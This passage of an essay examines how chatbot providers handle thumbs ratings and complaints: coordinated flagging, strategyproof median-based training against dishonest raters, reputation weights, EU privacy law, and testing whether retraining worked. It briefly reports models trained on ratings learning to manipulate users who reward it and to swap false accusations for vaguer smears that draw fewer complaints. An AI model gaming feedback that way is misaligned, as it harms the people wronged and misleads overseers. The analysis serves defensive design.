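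That seems the right policy for a chatbot provider too, since it would have little reason to object if the dentist used its product to write her complaint. The provider can put a word limit on its complaint form and treat any longer text as optional reading.

### When people flag together

Social media companies have dealt with organised flagging for much longer than chatbot providers. Crawford and Gillespie describe "Operation Smackdown", in which bloggers angry about pro-Muslim videos on YouTube directed their supporters to flag particular videos as promoting terrorism. The campaign began in 2007 and was still going in 2011. In 2012, a conservative group called Truth4Time was accused of organising flags against pro-gay groups on Facebook. One of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because gay-rights activists were flagging its members' posts.

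Crawford and Gillespie add that people also flag to play pranks on friends, hurt business rivals or take revenge for something that happened elsewhere, and that these motives are often impossible to tell apart. The absence of a flag is no easier to interpret, since some people dislike a post but think it should stay up.

Flagging together is often the only way for people without much influence to get a company's attention. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users who had recently flagged something, most of them from marginalised groups. More than half thought every user had a responsibility to flag content that broke the rules, and several called flagging a right. Some had flagged a post because friends asked them to, or because other Native American, queer or trans people did. The paper also cites a study of Taylor Swift fans who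 reported fake pornographic images of her on X, and their reports seem a legitimate use of the system.

Suppose a dentists' association hears about the false accusation and asks its members to check what the chatbot writes about them. Thirty find that it has accused them of something too, and they all complain the same evening in nearly the same words. This would look like an attack to a program that checks for coordination, even though all thirty complaints are justified.

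Asking whether flaggers are sincere doesn't separate protest from abuse very well, because a single campaign can contain believers, loyal friends and people who know the claim is false. The bloggers behind Operation Smackdown may well have believed that the videos promoted terrorism. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that when asked to flag a post, he might do it "without even checking it", because he trusted his friends.

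The provider doesn't have to sort them, because their motives have no bearing on whether the chatbot's answer is accurate.

### Whether mass reporting works

The most direct evidence comes from fieldwork in a Chinese district office responsible for online censorship, which Tony Huiquan Zhang et al. describe in *The China Quarterly*. The office had no authority to order platforms to remove posts, so its staff reported them as ordinary users would, with help from a team of nearly 100 people. In one week they reported 301 posts, and the platforms removed 286 of them, or 95%. Many of the targets were complaints about local matters, which didn't interest the national censors.

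The figure comes from the office's own weekly summary, and the platforms might have removed some of the posts anyway. Chinese platforms also have unusually strong reasons to be cautious. Still, they did not know that the reports came from officials. They already gave less weight to accounts that reported too often, which had made the staff's individual reports less effective but did not stop the organised ones.

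Elsewhere, researchers have mostly had to rely on people who lost posts or accounts. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, treats mass reporting as harassment intended to get social media creators' content removed and their accounts banned. Are (2024), in *Flagging as a silencing tool*, studied Instagram and TikTok users and notes that people who lose an account can't be sure whether anyone reported them. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* records TikTok's response to a March 2026 article alleging that coordinated reports led to mass removals of Ethiopian creators' content. Creators may blame hostile reports for removals that had another cause, and only the platforms have the data to check.

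Interviews with people who flag can't show how common misuse is. Zhang and colleagues' participants knew misuse happened, and one had friends who lost their accounts after hostile users reported them for spam, but none admitted to misusing flags themselves.

Some of this applies only loosely to chatbots. A person who reports a post can see within days whether the platform removed it, but someone who presses thumbs-down to change a model may wait months for the next version and may not be able to tell whether the flag had any effect. This makes campaigns less rewarding, but a successful one could do more damage because the provider would have to notice a gradual change in many answers and then trace it to old ratings.

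### Training that doesn't reward lying

A provider could try to train the model so that raters gain nothing by being dishonest, instead of trying to catch those who are. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied whether this is possible. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

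Ordinary methods are not strategyproof, because they add up or average everyone's preferences. One of the paper's examples has two raters, whom we can call Ann and Ben. Ann cares only about an answer's warmth, and Ben only about its accuracy. Answer A is moderately warm and moderately accurate. Answer B is warmer but has no accuracy.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's real score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
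| Ben's real score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Ann's score if she pretends to dislike accuracy | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ann pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, the model learns to give answer A. If Ann pretends that accuracy annoys her, when she is actually indifferent to it, the model learns to give answer B, which she prefers, and Ben gets nothing he wants. She can still be truthful about liking warmth.

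Kleine Buening and colleagues examine one existing training method designed for raters who disagree. They prove that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost as bad as possible, however many honest raters there are. They also cite earlier work showing that standard training on preferences resembles the Borda count, a voting system that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Voters can exploit this system by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

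#### What the median changes

The proposed method replaces the average with the median, the middle value. Suppose five raters weight accuracy at 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The average is 0.66 and the median is 0.8. If the first rater, Ann, claims a weight of −5, the average falls to −0.34, and the model learns to avoid accuracy. The median stays at 0.8, and she can move it only by claiming a weight above 0.8, which wouldn't help her because it would make the model more accurate.

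The full method has four steps:

1. It estimates each rater's weights separately, from the pairs of answers that the rater compared.
2. It works out a range of plausible weights for each rater, since a limited number of comparisons leaves some doubt.
3. It takes the median across raters for each feature, such as warmth or accuracy, which gives a range of plausible medians.
4. It chooses the model behaviour that scores best under the least favourable medians in that range.

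Estimation errors leave raters a little room to gain by lying, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most that a rater can gain is proportional to

κ × √(d ÷ n),

if we leave out a logarithmic term. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. To halve the possible gain, the provider needs four times as many comparisons from each rater.

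#### What it costs

Perfect strategyproofness can greatly reduce raters' total satisfaction. With k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case produce a model that delivers at most 1/k of the total satisfaction the best model would, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a 1970s theorem about voting, which shows that a strategyproof rule must in essence either follow one fixed voter or choose between the same two options every time. Either kind of rule can produce very bad results when raters disagree.

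The median method avoids this limit, but only under extra assumptions. Its shortfall in quality is at most roughly proportional to

√(d ÷ k) + κ* × k × √(d ÷ n),

where κ* is similar to κ but concerns only the best model's behaviour. The first part comes from using a median in place of an average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from estimation errors, and it grows with the number of raters. If the provider doubled the number of raters, it would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part from growing.

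A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three raters slightly like a joke about dentures and two find it deeply humiliating, the median rating is slightly positive. This is a serious drawback for flags, because the people with the most at stake are often a minority.

One assumption is that the model can change each feature without affecting the others. Meta's experiment with hearts suggests that this is often untrue, because the versions that earned more hearts were also less helpful. Chatbot users also rarely compare answers, and many rate only one or two, so the estimates for each user would be too rough to be very useful. The method seems better suited to a fixed group of paid raters.

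Using the median doesn't stop one person from posing as many raters either. In the gum treatment example, 30 of the first 40 votes were thumbs-ups, so the median was a thumbs-up. The 30 coordinated votes brought the total to 40 thumbs-downs and 30 thumbs-ups, which made the median a thumbs-down. If one person had cast those 30 votes from 30 accounts, that person would have controlled the result.

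### Defences for the training data

The simplest defence is a limit per account. If the clinic manager pressed thumbs-down 30 times from one account and the provider counted only one vote, approval of the gum treatment answers would fall from 75% to 73%. A limit does not stop 30 people voting from separate accounts, and it can hinder people with good reasons to report a lot. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, organisations that a regulator has recognised as experts in finding illegal content. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) reports one trusted flagger's account of a platform that let it report at most ten web addresses at a time, through a link that expired after an hour.

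A reputation score gives more weight to people whose earlier flags turned out to be right. One simple formula is

weight = (u + 1) ÷ (m + 2),

where m is the number of the account's earlier flags that reviewers have checked, and u is the number they upheld. A new account gets 0.5. An account with eight flags upheld out of ten gets 0.75, and one with none out of 18 gets 0.05. If the 30 coordinated voters all had that last record and the other 40 were new, approval would fall only to about 70%. If all 70 accounts were new, it would fall to 43%, as if the provider had no defence.

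A provider could give new accounts less weight, but that would also discount people who flag only once, when something has gone badly wrong. Most accounts would also have no record to judge them by, because most ratings never reach a reviewer.

The score must also measure accuracy rather than agreement with the majority. Crawford and Gillespie describe how the online game League of Legends introduced a system in 2011 in which players judged reports about other players' behaviour. Players earned points for voting with the majority and gradually lost access if they kept voting against it. A chatbot provider that copied this would discount users who correctly objected to a popular falsehood.

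When Zhang and colleagues asked their interviewees whether platforms should treat all flaggers equally, most said no. Four wanted platforms to consider a person's reporting history. Several wanted priority for celebrities and political leaders, which would help a falsely accused senator more than a falsely accused dentist. Others thought everyone should count the same.

Providers check for coordination by looking for bursts of similar flags. If a topic normally gets two thumbs-downs a week and suddenly gets 30 in an hour, the jump is very unlikely to be chance. The cause could be coordination, but it could also be a new version of the model that has started giving dangerous advice, or a news story that led people to check. The provider should hold such ratings back from training until someone has looked at the answers, rather than delete them automatically.

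The strongest defence is to review flags before training on them, which also catches honest mistakes. Campaigners can then get a reviewer's attention without influencing the decision. Reviewing all 30 flags at three minutes each would take an hour and a half, and probably less, since they concern the same few answers. YouTube used this kind of judgement in 2009, when it kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, a woman shot during protests in Iran. The video broke YouTube's rules on violence, but staff considered it newsworthy.

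Review works less well against a campaign over disputed values, because a reviewer can check only whether the answer followed the provider's written rules. Thumbs ratings may still count directly for tone or length. Limits and reputation scores are probably enough there, because a successful campaign for fewer emojis, for example, wouldn't do much harm.

### Why a suspect complaint still needs an answer

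All defences against strategic flagging make mistakes. Suppose a program that looks for coordinated flags wrongly marks 1% of the honest ones. If the provider discarded 1,000 of 100,000 honest ratings, the reward model would hardly change, and nobody would lose anything they had a right to. If it discarded 1% of 500 weekly complaints, it would ignore five people a week, or about 260 a year. The provider should therefore respond differently to the same warning signs in ratings and in complaints.

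| Warning sign | If the flag is a rating | If the flag is a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar flags arrive together | Hold them back until a reviewer has looked | Investigate what they have in common, then answer each person |
| The sender's earlier flags were baseless | Give it little weight | Decide it on the evidence |
| The sender has no record | Give it a modest weight | Treat it like any other complaint |
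| The text looks AI-written | Disregard the style | Ask for the main facts in a short form |

If 1,000 people send the same complaint about the same answer, the provider can settle it with one investigation and send them all the same explanation. The thirty dentists' complaints need separate checks because the chatbot accused each dentist of something different, but checking a licensing register thirty times would not take long.

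Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter reproduces, an online platform must stop processing notices and complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. It must warn the person first, and the suspension can last only for a reasonable period. The platform must assess each case individually, according to legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*.

This power is narrow because it covers only "manifestly" unfounded complaints. The European Parliament and Council explain in the Act's introduction that a complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could tell that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis. A complaint doesn't meet that test if someone had to check a register to find out it was wrong. The platform must also consider the number of baseless complaints, their share of everything the person sent, how serious the misuse was and,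 where possible, the person's intentions.

The share of complaints that are baseless matters because a platform that looked only at the count could suspend the wrong party. A consumer group that sends 1,000 complaints, 50 of them baseless, has sent more baseless complaints than a man who sends 20 that are all baseless, even though 95% of the group's complaints deserved an answer.

Article 23 applies only to online platforms, so it probably doesn't cover complaints about what a chatbot writes in a private chat. It would still be a good rule for a provider to adopt. It punishes only repeated and obvious abuse, and the warning gives a sincere person the chance to explain or stop. It doesn't allow a company to ignore someone's first complaint because 29 others arrived the same evening.

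Data protection law sets a similar limit that does apply to chatbots. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company may refuse a request for correction, or charge a reasonable fee, if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because the person keeps repeating it. A man who sent 20 baseless complaints last month therefore still has the same right to a correction as the dentist if the chatbot now falsely accuses him of fraud.

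## Privacy, consent and records

Reputation scores, appeals and corrections all depend on a record of who sent a flag. Many users would rather not leave that record, because a flag usually includes a private conversation.

### What a thumbs-down gives away

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let consumers keep their conversations out of training, and all make an exception for conversations that a user rates.

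According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, new ChatGPT conversations stay out of training once a user opts out. But if that user later presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. It may also train on conversations with its support service, only if the user has training enabled. OpenAI didn't mention support conversations in what seems to be an earlier version of the page.

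When a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It unlinks the conversation from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations.

When a Gemini user submits feedback with "Keep Activity" (the setting that saves chats) turned off, Google also collects the user's last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

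| | A user who has opted out and stays silent | The same user after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No training on new conversations | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude | No training, and a deleted chat leaves Anthropic's storage within 30 days | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation and keeps it for up to five years |
| Gemini | No training, and Google keeps chats for 72 hours | Google may train on the last 24 hours of chats and keeps what it reviews for up to three years |

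Google last updated its page on 10 August 2026, and the version on OpenAI's policy site is dated 13 March 2026. Anthropic's pages are undated. All three companies describe what they may do, so the table doesn't show how many rated conversations are used in training.

Withholding feedback doesn't guarantee complete privacy either. Anthropic can keep a chat for up to two years if its safety systems flag it as breaking the rules, according to *How long do you store my data?* Google uses all chats to protect itself and the public, sometimes with the help of human reviewers.

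Still, a person can lose privacy by complaining about an output. Suppose the dentist has turned off Keep Activity. In the morning she asks Gemini about a lump in her breast. In the evening she types in her own name, reads in the response that she committed fraud, and presses thumbs-down. Google may now keep both chats for three years. Without the feedback, it would normally have deleted both within days.

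OpenAI advised Allan Brooks to press thumbs-down. Under its current policy, someone who has opted out of training keeps more privacy by writing to support instead, which also makes that advice look worse.

### Whether the providers' reason holds

The providers defend the exception by arguing that feedback is voluntary and of little use without its context. OpenAI and Google both describe feedback as something the user chooses to give, and Google says the earlier chats help it understand what the user meant.

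If a user asks "What about the second one?" and gives the answer a thumbs-down, nobody can learn from that rating without seeing the earlier messages. Users who care more about privacy than about improving Gemini can choose not to rate answers.

The argument is much weaker for complaints. A reviewer needs context to decide whether the dentist is right, but that is a reason to let the reviewer read the conversation, not to train on it afterwards or to collect the chat about her health. She could select the messages that matter, and the reviewer could ask for more.

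When a person complains that an AI output contains false data about her, the complaint isn't voluntary in the same way as a rating. She has a legal right to have the data corrected, and she can exercise that right only by contacting the provider. Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to make it easier for people to use their rights and, in most cases, to charge nothing. If she has to let the provider train on a private conversation, she gives up some privacy to use her right, even though this isn't a fee in the ordinary sense.

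A provider that invites complaints through a button should not apply its terms for ratings to those complaints. Google and OpenAI both direct some complaints to the thumbs. Both also have separate routes for requests about personal data, and a provider could fairly say that the dentist can use those instead, provided people know about them.

Business customers get more choice. OpenAI shows the thumbs-down button in its developer playground only if the customer's organisation has enabled feedback sharing. Anthropic lets the owners of team accounts switch off the thumbs buttons, although a rating sent while they are on can still lead to training. Google promises work and school users of Gemini Notebook, which answers questions about uploaded documents, that it won't train on their content even if they send a rating. Google can therefore accept a rating without training on the conversation.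 But it also promises these users that no human reviewer will see their content, so a rating would be a poor way for them to complain.

The exception may also distort what the provider learns. If users are reluctant to hand over private chats, bad advice about mental health will draw fewer complaints than equally bad advice about cooking.

### What de-linking protects and what it prevents

De-linking protects senders from the people who read their flags. A reviewer who reads a conversation about a drinking problem doesn't see the sender's account name or email address, and neither does anyone who steals the reviewer's files.

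Removing user IDs protects people much less when the conversation itself identifies them. The dentist typed her own name, so a reviewer can still read it after the provider removes her user ID. A chat can also identify someone without a name. If it mentions a female dentist in a town with only three of them, and a son with a rare illness, her neighbours would recognise her at once.

De-linking her complaint would therefore stop the complaints staff from contacting her, but strangers could still recognise her. Without a separate record of the case, nobody could tell her the decision, hear her appeal or find her flag if she wanted to withdraw it.

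The provider should look for complaints first and de-link only the flags that remain. Some complaints turn up only when reviewers read flags whose senders didn't ask for action. If the provider had already de-linked those flags, the reviewers would recognise the complaints but be unable to answer most of them.

European law accounts for this problem but doesn't help complainants much. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company doesn't have to keep information that identifies people just so they can use their rights. If it can show that it can't tell whose data it has, the rights to access, correction and erasure don't apply unless the person supplies enough information to be identified. Similarly, under Google's policy, deleting a Gemini chat doesn't delete a copy that a reviewer has already seen, because that copy is no longer connected to the account.

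De-linking can also protect the provider, because a de-linked thumbs-down would be weak evidence in a defamation suit. There is no sign that any provider de-links flags for this reason, but the potential benefit to providers is a reason not to let them treat de-linking as a favour to complainants.

For ratings, a receipt code would solve part of the problem. The provider could show the sender a long random code and store it with the de-linked flag but not with the account. Anyone with the code could check what happened to the flag, or withdraw it, without giving a name. Most people would probably lose the code. The code also wouldn't be enough for the dentist's complaint, since she has to prove who she is.

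### One file for the dispute and one for training

A provider can avoid most of this conflict by keeping two separate stores.

| | Case file | Training copy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide the complaint, reply and handle an appeal | To improve the model |
| Contents | Her name, contact details, evidence, the disputed answer, the decision and the remedy | The question, the wrong answer and a corrected one, about an invented person |
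| Who can open it | Complaints staff | Developers |
| When the provider creates it | As soon as she complains | Only if she separately agrees |
| When the provider deletes it | In stages, after the case ends | On a fixed date, or when she withdraws |

For the dentist, it could work like this:

1. She complains and selects the messages that the reviewer needs to see.
2. The reviewer decides the case from the file and sends her the decision.
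3. The provider then asks whether it may make a training copy. It leaves the box unticked and tells her that the answer won't affect her correction.
4. If she agrees, someone replaces her name, her town and any unusual details, and a second person checks the result.
5. The copy gets a random number. Only the case file shows which number is hers, so staff can find the copy if she changes her mind.

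Asking a user for consent after her complaint is decided matters because she might otherwise agree out of fear that refusing would hurt her case. But people who already have what they wanted may ignore the request.

Suppose the provider upholds 300 complaints a week and 40% of those complainants agree to let a copy of their chat be used for training. That yields 120 copies a week, or about 6,200 a year. If removing personal details from each copy and checking it takes 15 minutes, the work takes 30 hours a week. The copies will underrepresent sensitive subjects, since people are less likely to agree when a chat was about their health or marriage.

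This limits the provider less than it seems to, because it can still turn upheld complaints into written rules and test questions without copying anyone's words. It has to ask for a copy of a conversation only when the conversation would teach the model something that staff couldn't easily invent.

The training copy is still personal data in the provider's hands as long as the case file links it to the user. Deleting that link would make her more anonymous, but she could no longer withdraw. Keeping the link seems better, provided that developers can't open the case files.

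### Reusing a complaint under the GDPR

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR contains the rule of purpose limitation. A company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what a company has to consider before it uses data for a new purpose without the person's consent or a law that allows it. For the dentist's complaint, the list might come out like this:

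- The link between the purposes: both concern better answers, but she asked for one correction, not a better model.
- The context: she wrote to use a legal right, and probably didn't expect to supply training data.
- The kind of data: the file connects a named person with a crime, and the GDPR gives data about criminal offences extra protection.
- The consequences: a model trained on the file might repeat the accusation she complained about.
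- The safeguards: replacing her name and town would remove most of the risk.

The complete file would probably fail this compatibility test. A well-stripped copy might pass, in which case the law may not require the separate consent in the two-store design. Consent is still safer for the provider, because with valid consent to the new use it doesn't have to show that the use is compatible.

A provider can avoid Article 6(4) by announcing at the start that it collects flags both to answer complaints and to train models, so that training isn't a new purpose. This seems fair for ratings, where training is the main purpose. For complaints, the provider would still need a legal basis for the training. Google relies on its legitimate interests when it uses Gemini data, including feedback, to improve its models. This basis requires it to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned.

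The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national regulators agree on common positions, dealt with that basis in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The opinion sets aside the question of compatible purposes, so it doesn't settle how Article 6(4) applies to complaints. But it accepts that legitimate interests can justify training if three conditions hold:

1. the company has a lawful, clear and real interest;
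2. it needs the data to pursue that interest;
3. the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

Using a complete complaint file makes the second condition hard to meet if a stripped copy would do. The third depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. According to the Board, telling people about a use isn't enough by itself to make them expect it. A user who has turned off training has made clear that they don't expect their data to be used for it, and a sentence on a help page is weak evidence that pressing thumbs-down changed that. A provider could argue that a notice shown at the button is much stronger evidence, which seems right for ratings.

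The EU may soon change these rules. On 21 October 2026, its member governments agreed on a position on data protection reform (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that a new Article 88bis would state that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. People would keep the right to object. The present rules still apply, as the European Parliament isn't expected to adopt its position until February 2027 and the text could change until the two sides agree.

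Critics and supporters disagree about how much the change would matter. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, and the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because the legal basis that the new article refers to requires it. That seems the more natural reading, although regulators might find it harder to rule against a company once the law names AI training as an example. Purpose limitation would apply under either reading, because it is a separate requirement from having a legal basis.

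The proposal would also allow sensitive data, such as health data, to remain in training sets only if it got there incidentally. A provider that deliberately collected flagged conversations about illness would have trouble calling them incidental. Under a new Article 25a, data without names would not count as personal for an outside company that couldn't identify anyone from it. This wouldn't exempt a provider that also holds the case files, or a contractor that labels data on the provider's behalf.

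### Other people in the conversation

A person who flags an output can consent only for themselves. If a patient presses thumbs-down on the accusation of fraud against the dentist, the provider removes the patient's ID from the stored conversation, but the dentist's name and the accusation remain. The dentist may never learn that this record exists. If she asks, the provider can search the text for her name, even though it can no longer identify who sent the flag.

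Many flagged chats contain more information about other people than about the sender, for instance when someone asks how to help a depressed sister. Providers differ in how much data they collect with the feedback. Anthropic leaves out files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied their contents into the chat, while Google includes data from connected apps.

Removing names automatically helps, but it is easy to miss one. If a program finds each mention of a name with probability r, and the chat mentions the name n times, the chance that at least one mention survives is

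1 − rⁿ.

With r = 98% and n = 10, that is about 18%. The real figure could be lower, because a program that recognises a name once will often recognise it every time, though it may also miss an unusual name every time. OpenAI promises only to "reduce" the personal information in its training data, which probably accurately describes what such tools can do.

A provider would do better to replace third parties in flagged chats with invented people in every training copy, and to leave out any conversation that would still point to a real person. Writing to everyone mentioned would often reveal that the sender had talked about them.

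### Withdrawing after training

The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires companies to make this as easy as giving it. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. This matters for training because a single early use can affect a model for as long as people use it.

For ordinary chats, Anthropic says that when a user turns off the training setting, it stops using their old and new chats for future training, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in training that is under way. Removing a fact from a trained model is slow and uncertain, so for most people the practical deadline for opting out is the date training starts.

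When a provider asks a complainant for consent to train on her complaint, it should tell her the deadline for withdrawing. For example, it could say that she can withdraw until 1 March, and that after this it will delete the training copy but can't guarantee to remove the complaint's influence from the model. The provider could also hold each copy for 30 days before anyone trains on it, which would cause little delay if it trains new versions only every few months.

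According to the Board's opinion, regulators can order a company that unlawfully trained a model on personal data to erase the data set or even the model. Regulators seem very unlikely to order the destruction of a large model over a few complaint files, since they have to act proportionately. Still, a provider that can show which copies it used, and who agreed to that use, is in a much better position than one that mixed complaints with ratings.

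### Records kept for a lawsuit

Privacy rules push companies to delete data that a complainant may need as evidence. If the dentist has turned off Keep Activity and complains four days after reading the accusation, Google may no longer have the conversation, so she should start by taking a screenshot.

The GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure when it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. It also lets people ask a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, if they need it for their own claim. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats to resolve disputes or comply with the law.

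Courts can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. At some point OpenAI's page on training data warned users that recent legal developments might affect how long it kept data, probably referring to this order. Such an order requires a company to keep conversations but does not authorize training on them.

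For complaints, deleting the file in stages seems the best compromise. The provider can delete the copy of the dentist's identity document as soon as it has verified her identity. It can keep the evidence and the letters until the deadlines for an appeal and a lawsuit have passed. In England, for instance, a defamation claim normally has to start within a year. Once the deadlines have passed, the provider needs only a short record of the false statement, the decision and the remedy, which it has to keep for as long as the filter that protects her is running.

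### When the company is sold

All these promises depend on the company that made them. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered substantially all its assets for sale (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), including users' chats.

In November, 42 attorneys general objected in court to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data came from more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to minors. It included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, some of them with characters that posed as therapists. Each chat was linked to the user's profile, IP address, and any risk score the company had given them.

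In its privacy policy, Character.AI told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that the same policy allowed it to transfer the data along with the business. Officials asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. The judge didn't require one but encouraged the company to consider it.

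*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that the leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order approving the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order also had to find that the buyer wasn't liable for users' interactions with the service before the sale. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after it.

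*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the same bidder won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. The company disputes that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says that user information is moving so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says that the buyer is committed to its privacy standards and that no data from under-18s' accounts will move. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, so it could still refuse or change the terms.

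Moving the chats with the service is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose them, but the buyer would get the data without the duties attached to it. None of these documents describes what would happen to complaints. If a complaint file moved on the same terms, the new owner would have the complainant's name, evidence and private conversation, but might not have to answer for the harm she complained about.

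While it is still solvent, a provider can promise in its terms that case files will go only to a buyer that takes over open complaints and keeps existing remedies in place. A bankruptcy court might not enforce such a promise, so the provider should also store as little as it can. Training copies need a separate rule, because someone who let one company train on a complaint hasn't agreed to let its buyer do the same. The buyer should ask again, and delete the training copy if the person doesn't reply.

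## Checking the change and answering the complainant

If the provider has trained its model to stop inventing disciplinary histories for professionals, it still has to check whether the training worked and tell the dentist what it did about her complaint.

### Building a test from complaints

Say the provider has upheld 400 complaints about false accusations against professionals. Before training starts, it sets aside 230 for testing. For each of those, staff write ten prompts that could trigger the same error. The dentist's complaint might lead to "Is she a good dentist?" and "Has she ever been in trouble?", then the same questions in Spanish, with spelling mistakes, or about an accountant. The names should come from public registers so that reviewers can check the answers.

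The provider has to split the material into training and test data by complaint rather than by prompt. If one question about the dentist went into the training data and another into the test, the model could pass by memorizing her case. The test also needs new complaints from time to time, because developers who keep looking at results on the same complaints tend to pick versions that happen to do well on those.

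Both the old and the new model then answer every prompt. Staff should first run the test with the output filters off, since a filter would hide the model's errors. They should then repeat it with the filters on to check what patients would see. Reviewers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should mark refusals separately, because a model that refused to discuss any professional would make no false accusations.

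The provider must also decide beforehand what to do if the new model fails. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block a release.

### How many prompts it takes

Rare errors need large tests. If p₁ is the old model's error rate and p₂ the new one's, the number of prompts each model has to answer is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

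The 1.96 stands for 95% confidence: if the training changed nothing, the test would wrongly report a difference about 5% of the time. The 0.84 stands for 80% power: if the training really lowered the error rate from p₁ to p₂, the test would detect this 80% of the time. For a fall from 2% to 1%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

| Error rate before and after | Prompts for each model |
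|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

A test of 100 prompts would be nearly useless here. Even if the training had halved the error rate, the new model would have almost a 40% chance of making at least as many errors on the test as the old one.

The 2,300 is only a guide, because several things can change it:

- Using the same prompts for both models can help. If the new model fixes half the old errors and makes no new ones, about 800 prompts are enough. If its errors fall on unrelated prompts, the provider still needs 2,300.
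- Variations of one complaint are not fully independent. In the worst case, where all ten prompts always go right or wrong together, 2,300 prompts are worth no more than 230. More complaints therefore help more than more variations.
- Marking errors blur the result. If a program marks the answers and wrongly calls 1% of the good ones false, the provider needs about 3,900 prompts.

### Looking for damage nearby

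A model that has learned not to accuse dentists may also stop reporting real convictions. The provider should therefore ask the model about dentists who did lose their licences, politicians with criminal records, and how to complain about a dentist. It should also run its usual tests of unrelated abilities.

The same formula gives about 430 questions per model to detect a fall from 95% to 90% in correct answers about real licence losses. A provider that asked each model only 50 and found "no significant difference" would have learned very little about whether the change was safe.

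Some damage will appear only after release, so developers have to keep the old version ready to restore. When OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users, it first changed the system prompt to limit the harm. Restoring the previous model then took about 24 hours.

### Why fewer complaints prove little

It would be much cheaper just to count complaints before and after the change. But the number of complaints depends on three things:

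complaints = N × h × r,

where N is the number of answers, h is the share of answers that wrong someone, and r is the chance that such an answer leads to a complaint. If complaints fall from 500 a week to 250, the provider may have halved h, but a halving of r would look exactly the same.

People may complain less because they have given up, especially since few seem to get a reply, or because a designer has moved the feedback button into a menu. The model may also have learned to avoid complaints without avoiding the harm. For example, it could replace "she lost her licence for fraud" with "some patients have raised concerns", which damages the dentist almost as much and is harder to disprove. Models trained on simulated users' ratings have learned to manipulate only the users who reward manipulation.

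A rise in complaints is just as ambiguous. If complaints doubled after the provider made its form easier to find, the increase might be a good sign, because more users with problems would be reporting them.

Giving the new model to a random half of users for a few weeks solves part of the problem. Both halves have the same button and read the same news, so the button and the news can't explain a difference in complaints. But users may still object less to the new model's mistakes because it words them more agreeably, so reviewers also have to read a random sample of answers from each model, whether or not anyone complained.

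### Whether YouTube's buttons worked

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, randomly assigned volunteers to groups to test whether YouTube's feedback buttons do what users expect. For *Does this button work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers shared data about their recommendations through a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* describes how the button looked the same to everyone but sent YouTube a different signal for each group, and no signal for the control group.

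Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the user had already rejected. Research assistants and a machine learning model judged the resemblance. Compared with sending nothing, the four signals prevented these shares of bad recommendations:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
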